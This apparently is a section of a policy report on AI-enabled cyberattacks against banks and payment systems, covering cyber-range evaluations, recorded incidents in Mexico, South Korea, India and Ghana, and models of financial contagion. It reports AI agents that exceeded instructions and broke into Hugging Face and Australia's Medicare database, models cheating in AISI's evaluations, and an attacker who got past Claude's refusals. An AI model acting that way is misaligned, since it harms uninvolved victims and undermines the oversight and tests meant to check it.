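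AISI's earlier ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, whereas a large bank has many thousands. Zero Energy removed two of the most obvious weaknesses of those tests, the planted route and the lax security controls, but it still doesn't penalize a model for easily detected actions.

The absence of defenders in the ranges matters a great deal because it lets the model retry failed steps unopposed, and long attacks depend on recovery more than on any other ability. In the 32-step example, a second try at each failed step raised the success rate from 19 to 92 per cent. A security team that notices the first failure can prevent the second try.

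Irregular's results suggest that models have improved least at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on its evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent, though Astra did far better on long scenarios. If that pattern holds on real networks, the risk to a bank with a good monitoring team has grown less than the Zero Energy results imply. The risk has grown much more for a small supplier with nobody watching its systems at night than for the bank. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to start after one working day ended and finish before the next began.

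A few tests do add defenders. The security company Alias Robotics set attacking AI agents against an automated defender that closed network connections and changed security rules during the attack. Its article *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-grade configurations. The company promotes its own defensive tools in the same article, so its figures deserve caution. Even by those figures, attackers still succeeded about half the time in some set-ups. AISI said that it was also adding active defences to its own tests, and independent results from those tests would be stronger evidence.

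Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens and expected models to do better with more. Attackers can also build better software around a model than the simple set-up AISI uses for its narrow tasks.

Safety precautions widen the gap between test conditions and real attacks, so tests may understate what a model could do for criminals, who have no reason to take such precautions. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people and systems, and it paused its highest-risk tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*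 (2026) describes.

Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a quirk of the test has not shown that it could complete the intended attack, but it may have shown skill at finding unintended ways in, which is also useful to an attacker.

The range results are good evidence that the best models can take over a modestly defended network that nobody is monitoring. They are much weaker evidence that the models could take over the network of a large bank, which has more machines and a security team watching for attacks.

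### How far open-weight models trail

All the models that have solved Zero Energy are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and control who uses them. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed models. After that, attackers can use the same abilities without a developer controlling their access.

In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The 7-month figure came from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the cyber ranges less for estimating the lag because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an attacker does.

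Open-weight models then improved quickly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap was wider in exploit development. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

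By the autumn its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as Anthropic's model on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October, and made its weights available for anyone to download in November, a lag of about five months.

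AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. This is still a concern because the models that become freely available after that delay are much more powerful than those of a year ago. If the gap stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model as able as GPT-6 Astra, which dates from early September, will arrive between early January and early April 2027. This estimate could easily be wrong because it rests on a handful of models and Astra's abilities may be harder to copy than those of its predecessors. AISI gave a similar warning in July about the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring, and Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have matched that jump within months.

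The lag also overstates the time available if attackers can defeat a closed model's safeguards, because they then do not have to wait for anyone to publish weights. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that defeats safeguards even on the best-defended systems. Attackers who use a closed model still depend on accounts that the developer can close, which provides some protection.

Many defenders also started late. The organisations OpenAI selected for GPT-6 Cyber got it two months after Astra's general release. On the same estimate, they would have two to five months with it before an open-weight model reaches Astra's level. A bank that has to wait for its supplier's patches could use up most of that time on a single round of repairs.

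## Recorded attacks and incidents involving AI

In a cyber range, researchers choose the model and record every command it runs. After a real attack, investigators usually have only the traces the attacker left on the victim's machines, and must infer from these whether an AI model took part. Real attacks show what harm follows when victims can defend themselves, which most ranges cannot show, but they are weaker evidence of what AI contributed.

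### What Anthropic saw in its own accounts

The developer of a closed model can see how attackers use it better than most investigators can, because it can read its customers' requests. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. It classified 13,873 actions from those accounts, about 17 each, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 tactics such as gaining access or stealing passwords. *When machines attack* reports that AI had helped with all 14. The most common tactic was weakening the victim's defences to avoid detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol.

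Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the actors as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. It concludes that AI is lowering the skill needed for a capable attack. That is plausible, but the share could have risen for other reasons. If the number of medium- and high-risk actors stayed at 100 while the number of low-risk actors fell from 200 to 80, the share would still rise from 33 to 56 per cent. Anthropic may also have become better at recognising medium- and high-risk actors. The study covers only people who used Claude and were caught, and it ended before Mythos Preview reached its first outside users.

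The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than the year before. It also found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to others, down from roughly 48. This average includes attacks made without AI, so AI may explain only part of the drop.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it judged to be working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. *When machines attack* describes an attack of this kind, in which Claude Code ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed a person at only a few key moments.

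Anthropic could read the group's sessions, so it has strong evidence that AI took part, but it gave outsiders few technical details to check. The percentage measures Claude's share of the labour. A state-backed group can usually find more labour, so this one might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, at greater expense.

### One attacker and nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. These findings come from an investigation by the security firm Gambit Security, summarised in *When machines attack*. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million presumably includes duplicate records or people who have died.

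The attacker relied on Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit estimates that Claude Code, which costs about $20 a month for a basic subscription, carried out 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity. The models sorted through data from hundreds of servers, picked out valuable targets and adapted exploits to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. But the attacker broke into several of the agencies by hand. Claude sometimes refused requests or asked for proof that the work was authorised, and the attacker found ways around these refusals. Gambit's knowledge of the refusals suggests that it could read the attacker's sessions, which would make its account direct evidence of AI's role.

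This case shows what AI added more clearly than the other misuse cases do, because one person handled as much information as a team of analysts normally would. But standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the holes the attacker used, so a patient team without AI might have got in too. The case is also weak support for duties that bind only the newest models, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and OpenAI had released better models before the campaign began.

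### Banks and payment firms in autumn 2026

Many of the autumn's attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, a newer kind of software that directs AI agents through the steps of an attack after a person has described the goal in words. Developers originally built them for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The best known is ARTEX, which comes from China. A framework needs a language model to run on, and the user can often choose a cheap one.

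South Korea's banks were early victims, in breaches that came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that at least seven financial institutions and 68,000 people were affected. A week later, the regulator's count had grown to 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) gave the same figures on 19 October, when the heads of five large banks answered questions in parliament.

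The victims ranged from major banks to cryptocurrency businesses. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Regulators found no evidence that the attackers had obtained account or card numbers. The known harm is therefore a loss of privacy and a risk that fraudsters will use the data later.

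The best evidence of AI's role comes from CrowdStrike, which found that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The attacker also used China's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, which can run on other companies' models. CrowdStrike saw prompts in Chinese and concluded that the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session the attacker asked for help with a security researcher's CV, first giving a birth date that implied an age of 19 and then an age of 26, so the CV may be fictional.

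These sessions are good evidence about one attacker, but regulators had not established whether the same group attacked all 16 firms. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents being used in at least some of the attacks.

The regulator also inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130, or 23 per cent. Common deficiencies included missing patches and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. In the cyber ranges, models did best on unmonitored networks, and a fair number of financial firms seem to leave theirs unmonitored at night.

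CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned in November of AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that process payments linked to the government. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers altered business records or changed who could approve a payment, and the victim's own systems then paid out as usual without raising an alarm.

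A dishonest employee could do the same without AI, but CERT-In says AI made the campaign faster, cutting the time from first access to final damage from days to a few hours. A bank that compares its records once a day may therefore find the change only after the money has gone. CERT-In did not publish a total loss or name the culprits in this advisory, although it had earlier blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms. India's cybercrime centre describes the losses as "multi-crore" (a crore is 10 million rupees, very roughly $100,000). The centre also found that attackers had got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers.

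There is much less evidence from Latin America. PYMNTS's *Hackers Employ Grok and Claude to Attack LatAm Banks* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a group called CyberCartel used AI agents from several well-known companies to automate its attacks. If the report is right, the group, unlike the Korean attacker, relied on closed models, whose developers can ban an account once they notice the misuse. But a single news report is not enough to establish how much the agents did, and this one provides no firm evidence on losses.

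### The payment outage in Ghana

A more serious case followed in late November 2026, when Ghana lost part of its instant payment system. The affected channels move money between banks, and between bank accounts and mobile money wallets, which let people pay by phone. They normally carry about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman reports in *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026) that significant parts were still offline on 2 December, after nearly a week.

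Greig's *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (2026) reports that the outages affected dozens of banks. The Bank of Ghana, the central bank, lowered daily limits on accounts and wallets and allowed branches to stay open longer. It found no evidence that attackers had reached customers' deposits. Banks also took some apps and internet services offline, so part of the disruption may have come from the response, as it did in the American case that Kotidis and Schreft studied. The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) reports that the attacks were largely contained by 6 December.

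The governor of Ghana's central bank, Johnson Pandit Asiama, blamed "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work on a target together. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) reports the bank's explanation that these agents are hard to detect because they use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools. This explanation describes agent swarms in general and is not evidence that one attacked Ghana. Britain's NCSC, by contrast, finds the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect.

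The banks first gave a different explanation. The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026) reports that four of them attributed their outages on 27 November to maintenance, and a fifth cited technical difficulties. Both sides had reasons to prefer their version. A bank may want to avoid alarming its customers, and officials whom a member of parliament has accused of negligence may prefer to blame a sophisticated new weapon.

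Ghana's communications minister told parliament that the government knew who was behind the attacks and how they had worked, but did not name anyone. President John Mahama gave a task force a week from 30 November to report. A cyberattack likely contributed to the outage, but it is still uncertain how much of the outage AI agents caused.

Cyber incidents of all kinds cost Ghana GH¢209.7 million in the first nine months of 2026, up from GH¢22.5 million in the whole of 2025. The number of incidents rose only from 4,604 to 4,938, so the average loss rose almost ninefold. A few very large thefts could explain the increase just as well as AI could.

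### What government agencies report

Britain's NCSC, which sees many cases at once and can therefore judge trends better than any single victim, has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the rise mainly to frameworks such as ARTEX, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers who use these frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and spend less.

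However, the NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit is new. It judges that the tools give the AI agents no capability a typical attacker lacks, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned on 3 November of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

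The NCSC, which does not sell security products, has produced the most useful single assessment of the autumn's attacks. Its American counterpart, CISA, agrees with it in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which concludes that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations more quickly but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploit. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

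If the NCSC is right, banks could have stopped most of these attacks with measures they already knew about, and duties on AI developers would have been a roundabout way to prevent them. The danger may still have grown, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one disaster even if each attempt is no more dangerous than before.

The assessment also describes the tools available in one autumn. On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC itself described a step change in AI's offensive ability. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaking into Asian universities had used the Cairn framework to find what may be a zero-day, which would go beyond exploiting known weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC does not expect AI to change attackers'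 goals fundamentally. This is somewhat reassuring for banks, since most criminals want money.

The FBI issued warnings in November and December, the first of which described ARTEX. Attackers can gain privileged access, the kind that administrators have, in under three hours, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours. Can Companies Stop Them?* (2026). The same article mentions one compromise that affected more than 2,250 organisations sharing an outside technology provider. Canadian officials also handled incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

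The second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. It named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that officials attributed most of the large technology outages of the preceding weeks to technical faults.

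The December warning also lists signs of an AI-enabled attack, including rapid bursts of traffic, quick changes after a failed request, new accounts that appear within seconds, and the word "artex" in the labels the attacking software uses to identify itself. The FBI cautions that attackers may change those labels. Investigators who rely on the labels will therefore miss careful attackers. They may also mistake an ordinary automated script for an AI agent if they rely on speed.

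Counts of breaches don't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or under 7 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches reportedly involve AI. News of the attacks may have led companies to check their systems and report older breaches, so the rise in reports could exceed the rise in attacks.

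Greig (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that firms that help victims recover saw 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in November than a year earlier. If AI caused all of that increase, between 23 and 50 per cent of the November breaches would not have happened without it. Greig also lists recent breaches at American agencies, including the Treasury, the FBI and the CIA, but many of these breaches have not been publicly tied to AI.

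### Incidents without an attacker

An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, and members of Congress cite the incident in support of new bills. Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, so a lasting breach there could affect companies with no connection to OpenAI.

The model's behaviour can be explained without a malicious aim. A model pursuing a task may use another company's system as a means of completing it, just as models in AISI's tests reached their goals by unintended routes. This matters for predicting attacks, because the behaviour of such a model is not specifically directed at money or disruption. The victim still has to investigate the break-in and secure its systems.

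In a second case, Australian officials reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked the country's Medicare database, which contains personal data on most of its citizens. Smalley reports that OpenAI told the government only several weeks later, by emailing a generic public address. An OpenAI executive apologised to the Australian parliament on 6 October. OpenAI now requires its staff to notify such victims quickly, and says it recently did so within 48 hours of a suspected breach.

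According to The Hacker News, CERT-In has also disclosed that AI agents exceeded their instructions during research and evaluation and gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Anthropic and AISI have had such incidents in their own tests, so the problem extends beyond one company or one faulty test.

These incidents are better evidence about AI than the criminal cases are. The developer usually has a full record of what its model did, and there is no human attacker's contribution to separate out, because the break-in would not have happened without the model. Disclosure is the weak point, because the developer holds the best evidence and is also at fault. The Medicare case shows that the victim may not hear of the break-in for weeks.

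The known harm has so far been modest. Agents reached systems and data they should not have, but none of these accounts describes an agent shutting down a service that the public relies on. This may be partly luck. An agent with access to a payment system could stop it by mistake, for instance by changing a setting or overloading a server.

Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, describes agents logging in to accounts without the banks' approval. Where a customer has given an agent their login details and asked it to check a balance or pay a bill, the access is neither an attack nor misuse, and counting it as an attack would overstate the threat. However, when an agent logs in with the right password, the bank cannot easily tell whether the customer or a thief sent it. If such agents become common, banks will find it harder to spot real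 attacks by looking for automated behaviour.

### How near the cases come to severe harm

The most important figure for policy is uplift, the extra harm or success an attacker achieves by using AI. None of these cases measures it directly, because nobody can rerun the attack without the AI. The Mexican case comes closest, since investigators could compare one person's output with that of a normal team. Ordinary criminals could also have exploited the weaknesses that officials describe in India and South Korea. AI most likely changed how many of those weaknesses attackers could find and use in the same month, which is easier to see in national totals than in any one breach.

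The public record is also skewed in two directions. Current frameworks generate a lot of easily detected activity, so investigators mostly catch attackers who use them carelessly and may miss a quieter attacker with a better model. Victims have a reason to exaggerate AI's part, since blaming a new and unstoppable weapon is less embarrassing than admitting to a missing patch. It is hard to say which error is larger.

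Some American AI laws and bills set a damage threshold of $1 billion. None of the cases has a documented loss near that amount.

| Case | Largest published figure | What it would take to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Mexican agencies | Data on up to 195 million people | A cost of about $5 per person |
| South Korean financial firms | About 100,000 records | A cost of $10,000 per record |
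| Indian payment fraud | "Multi-crore" unauthorised transactions | Roughly 10,000 crore rupees |
| Ghana, all cyber incidents from January to September | GH¢209.7 million, about $18 million | About 56 times that loss |

The Mexican incident is the only one of these that could plausibly reach the damage threshold. Fraud and replacing people's documents could cost $5 per person, but nobody has shown that they did, and such costs might not count under a law that covers only property damage. The Ghanaian figure covers the months before the payment outage, whose cost is still unknown. The outage could have delayed payments worth about $1.8 billion, the amount the affected channels would normally carry in a week, but most delayed payments are not lost.

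Ghana's outage is also the only case in which a critical financial service stopped, and the stoppage was partial. It lasted nearly as long as the outage in the British government's reasonable worst case, but mobile money wallets kept working under lower limits. In October they had handled GH¢552 billion, almost five times as much as the two main channels that failed. Many Ghanaians also still pay in cash, a fallback that people in a more digital economy might lack.

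Whether the Ghana attack counts as a case of severe harm from AI therefore depends mostly on what the task force finds. Commands or prompts recovered from the attackers' software, like those CrowdStrike obtained in South Korea, would be strong evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. The attack's speed and its many simultaneous sources would be much weaker evidence, because criminals flooded banks with automated traffic long before they had AI agents.

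## How a cyberattack could spread through the financial system

Authorities single out finance mainly because a cyberattack on a bank can cause damage so quickly. A factory's customers can usually wait a few days for their goods if its computers fail, but when a bank's computers fail, other banks may not receive money they were expecting that afternoon, and some of them need it to make their own payments. Banks also owe money to depositors and lenders who can withdraw it within hours, so a loss of confidence can do harm before anyone knows what the attackers did.

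Aldasoro and colleagues add that banks and payment systems are among the most targeted sectors and depend on long chains of outside software. They also see a reason for governments to step in. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software pays for the whole search, while every other user shares the benefit, so banks may search too little on their own.

Most attacks on banks do not threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* lists the services that are vital to financial stability: payments, clearing and settlement; deposits and lending; and insurance and the activities that support markets. An attack becomes a systemic problem only if it interrupts at least one of these services widely or for a long time. The autumn's thefts of customer records in South Korea did not interrupt any of them.

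### A shared supplier fails

When a supplier that sends payments for many banks goes offline, money keeps arriving in those banks' accounts at the central bank but cannot leave. If the banks waiting for that money then delay their own payments, the shortage spreads. In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, continuity plans at the supplier and its customers cut the initial disruption by more than half.

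Banks can also share a weakness without depending on the same company's service. If a hundred banks run the same database program on their own machines, one flaw exposes them all, although an attacker still has to break into each bank separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, treats this as a separate danger from reliance on a single supplier. AI also changes this danger the most, because breaking into a hundred banks used to take a large team and a lot of time.

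Banks often cannot tell which suppliers they have in common, partly because they may know little about their suppliers' own suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns that the EU's register of financial firms' technology suppliers may miss links further down the chain, and some firms do not have to keep a register. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that each customer of a big supplier also has a reason to leave the checking to the others.

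### A payment or clearing system stops

Some market infrastructure is hard to replace because it reduces the money banks need. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million and B owes A $90 million. Fedwire moves each payment in full, so A needs $100 million if it has to pay first. In a system that uses netting, which subtracts one debt from the other, A needs only $10 million.

American banks rely heavily on two such systems, CHIPS for large dollar payments and CLS for settling currency trades. In 2018 each processed about $1.7 trillion a day. If either stopped, its members could send the same payments over Fedwire, but they would lose the benefit of netting. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the extra payments would equal about three times the members' reserves for CHIPS and twice their reserves for CLS. Banks therefore could not easily send them all over Fedwire. Fedwire also lacks CLS's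 protection against one side of a currency trade paying without being paid.

Accidents have already interrupted payment systems. Adrian and colleagues cite the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's central payment services, and a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's payment system. They conclude that an operational failure can spill over into core markets.

### The records become unreliable

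An attacker who alters a bank's records can do more lasting damage than one who shuts down its machines, because the machines still appear to work. Suppose an attacker changes account balances for three weeks before the bank notices. The nightly backups have copied the false balances, and the last clean copy lacks three weeks of genuine payments. The bank has to rebuild its accounts by comparing them with the records of its customers and other banks. In the meantime, it can hardly make large payments, because Fedwire payments are final.

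A central bank can lend to a bank in this position, but the loan does not establish which customer owns what. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to declare a bank holiday to give the bank time to recover. CeFPro Connect, a trade site, reports that financial firms are being urged to consider back-up systems with no connection to their main network. Disconnection stops an intruder from reaching the copy, but the records may already have been false when the bank copied them, so the bank also needs to keep older copies and check them.

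### Customers and lenders withdraw money

After an attack, people may not know which banks are safe. The Federal Reserve (2022) warns that this uncertainty could cause runs on the victim's trading partners, on its competitors or on parts of its business that the attack did not affect. It compares such runs to the panic buying that emptied petrol stations after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel distributor.

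A bank run caused by a cyberattack could do more harm to healthy banks than to the bank that was attacked. Depositors in a run usually hurry because those who withdraw first get all their money. If the attack has also stopped withdrawals, customers of that bank gain nothing by hurrying. But customers of other banks can still withdraw, and they have a reason to if they suspect that their bank uses the same software.

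A cyberattack can stop lenders from lending even if they have not lost confidence in their borrowers. Banks and investment funds borrow large sums overnight against securities such as government bonds. A lender whose systems are down cannot renew these loans, so its borrowers lose that funding even if their own computers are working. *Short Circuiting Short Term Funding*, a 2026 working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, simulates such outages using confidential data on these loans. It finds that outages starting early in the day can do more damage when firms are slow to recover.

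### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of contagion is a study by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They call it a pre-mortem because it examines how an attack would damage the system before one has done so. The study uses data on 2018 Fedwire payments, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day, and on banks' end-of-day reserves, the money they hold at the Federal Reserve and use to pay each other. The five most active banks accounted for close to half of all payments.

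The researchers choose one of those five banks and one day in 2018, and assume that the bank can receive payments all day but cannot send any. This is plausible because Fedwire credits a payment when the sender's instruction arrives, whether or not the receiving bank's computers are running. The researchers call the attacked bank a "liquidity black hole". They assume that all the other banks make the payments they actually made that day, then recalculate every bank's closing reserves. They repeat this for each of the five banks on each day of the year.

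A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. If a bank's reserves averaged $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, it counts as impaired below $8 billion. An impaired bank has much lower reserves than usual, but it may be far from failing.

Losing one of the five banks impaired only 6 per cent of institutions on average, but many of these were very large, and together they held about 38 per cent of bank assets. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31 per cent of the network. The working paper states that its 38 per cent excludes the attacked bank, but its analysis of longer attacks gives a first-day figure of just over 30 per cent with that bank excluded, so the lower number is safer to quote.

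The study also varies the attack in several ways:

- **Hoarding.** Banks may stop paying when they notice that money is not arriving. This made the share of impaired banks only slightly larger, but the value of unsent payments could exceed 2.5 times a day's US economic output. Most of that value was transfers between financial firms, some of which could wait or cancel out.
- **Timing.** An attack on a day that is busy every year did about 11 per cent more damage than average. Choosing the target's own busiest days raised this to 25 per cent, and choosing the worst day for the whole network raised it to 63 per cent.
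- **A shared supplier.** An attack on a supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks impaired 60 per cent of the banking system by assets, including the supplier's own customers.
- **Smaller banks.** On 40 per cent of days, losing a well-chosen group of banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets could impair one of the top five. The median group had only three members.
- **Duration.** Reserves fell short by $122 billion after one day and by about $1 trillion after five, when 37 per cent of institutions would have had none left.

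The results on timing suggest that AI could help attackers choose when to strike, as well as help them break in. An attacker has to sort through a lot of stolen data to learn a bank's busiest days, and AI models did this kind of sorting for the attacker in Mexico. Picking the worst day for the whole network would be much harder, because the researchers identified those days afterwards from confidential data.

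Some of the study's assumptions raise its estimates of the damage. An attacked bank that could send at least its most urgent payments by hand would do less harm, and the five-day figures assume that the Federal Reserve does nothing and that other banks keep paying. Leaving out runs by depositors and lenders lowers the estimates. The real attack on a supplier disrupted only a tiny share of Fedwire payments, which shows that the damage depends heavily on whether the largest banks lose their connection. The study's percentages describe what would follow if attackers stopped a major bank from sending payments for a day, but the study does not estimate how likely that is.

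A follow-up paper, *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), finds that the system was about 50 per cent more vulnerable at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic than during the rest of 2020. Payments had become more concentrated, and banks were shorter of money during the day. An attacker could therefore cause more disruption by waiting for a financial crisis and making it worse.

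### A model that follows the risk over time

The pre-mortem describes the network in a single year. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built a quarterly index that also includes how active attackers are and how weak each firm's defences are. In simplified form:

index = attackers' activity × the sum, over all firms, of (vulnerability × importance to the system)

The estimate of attackers' activity is based on about 300,000 incidents from 2012 to 2024 and other data, such as a measure of geopolitical tension. A firm's vulnerability is a forecast of its cyber incidents, based on its past incidents, revenue and 51 security ratings. One version of the index measures importance by rerunning the pre-mortem's simulation for the 200 banks that send the most payments by value. Another version uses how far prices would fall if an attacked firm suddenly had to sell its assets, and how much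 other holders of the same assets would lose.

The index multiplies its parts, so increases in them compound. If AI raised both attackers' activity and every firm's vulnerability by 50 per cent, the index would rise by 125 per cent.

Five banks account for most of the payments-based index. Among technology suppliers, Microsoft accounts for more than half of the risk, followed by Google, Cisco and Apple. These companies' products also had the most published flaws over the previous five years, so the flaws AI models are finding so quickly are often in software that most large banks use. The high counts don't mean the software was written unusually carelessly, because people search more for flaws in popular products.

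The index is a limited guide to the present danger. Its data end in 2024, before any model could build exploits reliably, and it measures change since late 2021, not a probability or a loss in dollars. Baker and Lee also assume that attackers do not choose targets for their importance to the financial system. That assumption is more realistic for criminals seeking money than for a hostile state seeking disruption.

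### What past incidents cost

Four well-known incidents give a sense of scale. None of them needed advanced AI, and none caused a financial crisis.

| Incident | What happened | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Forged payment orders emptied part of a central bank's account | More than $100 million | Money transferred out |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread from a Ukrainian accounting program | About $10 billion | Damage to firms worldwide |
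| ICBC's US unit, 2023 | Ransomware stopped a firm from settling trades in US government bonds | About $9 billion | Money temporarily owed to another bank |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty security update crashed Windows computers | More than $5 billion | Costs to the 500 largest US companies |

The Bangladesh figure comes from Eisenbach and colleagues. The attackers tried to move nearly $1 billion, but banks stopped most of the orders. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate. American and British officials blamed the Russian military for that attack, which was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies elsewhere, such as the shipping line Maersk. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident. The ESRB, which gives the figure for it, says it is widely regarded as the largest operational incident in history.

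The $9 billion ICBC figure, which comes from press reports, is the amount the firm briefly owed BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, when it could not complete them. The firm's Chinese parent supplied money to cover the debt, and the loss was far smaller. A less wealthy parent might have been unable to help, which could have left BNY Mellon with the unpaid debt.

The two most costly incidents, NotPetya and CrowdStrike, both spread through updates to software that many firms shared. The two that began inside a single financial institution stayed mostly contained. This fits the simulations, in which a shared supplier does more damage than a single large bank. Total cost also seems to be a poor guide to the danger for the financial system. NotPetya cost roughly a hundred times as much as the Bangladesh theft, but many firms across many industries shared the loss. A much smaller sum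 could do more harm to the financial system if it were missing from the payment system on a busy afternoon.

### What the authorities concluded in 2026

Bessent and Powell met the heads of the big banks in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Adrian and colleagues take the American response as a sign that policymakers at the highest level had begun to see frontier AI as a financial stability issue. In mid-May, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that current models could already outperform a skilled practitioner at cyberattacks, and do so faster and more cheaply.

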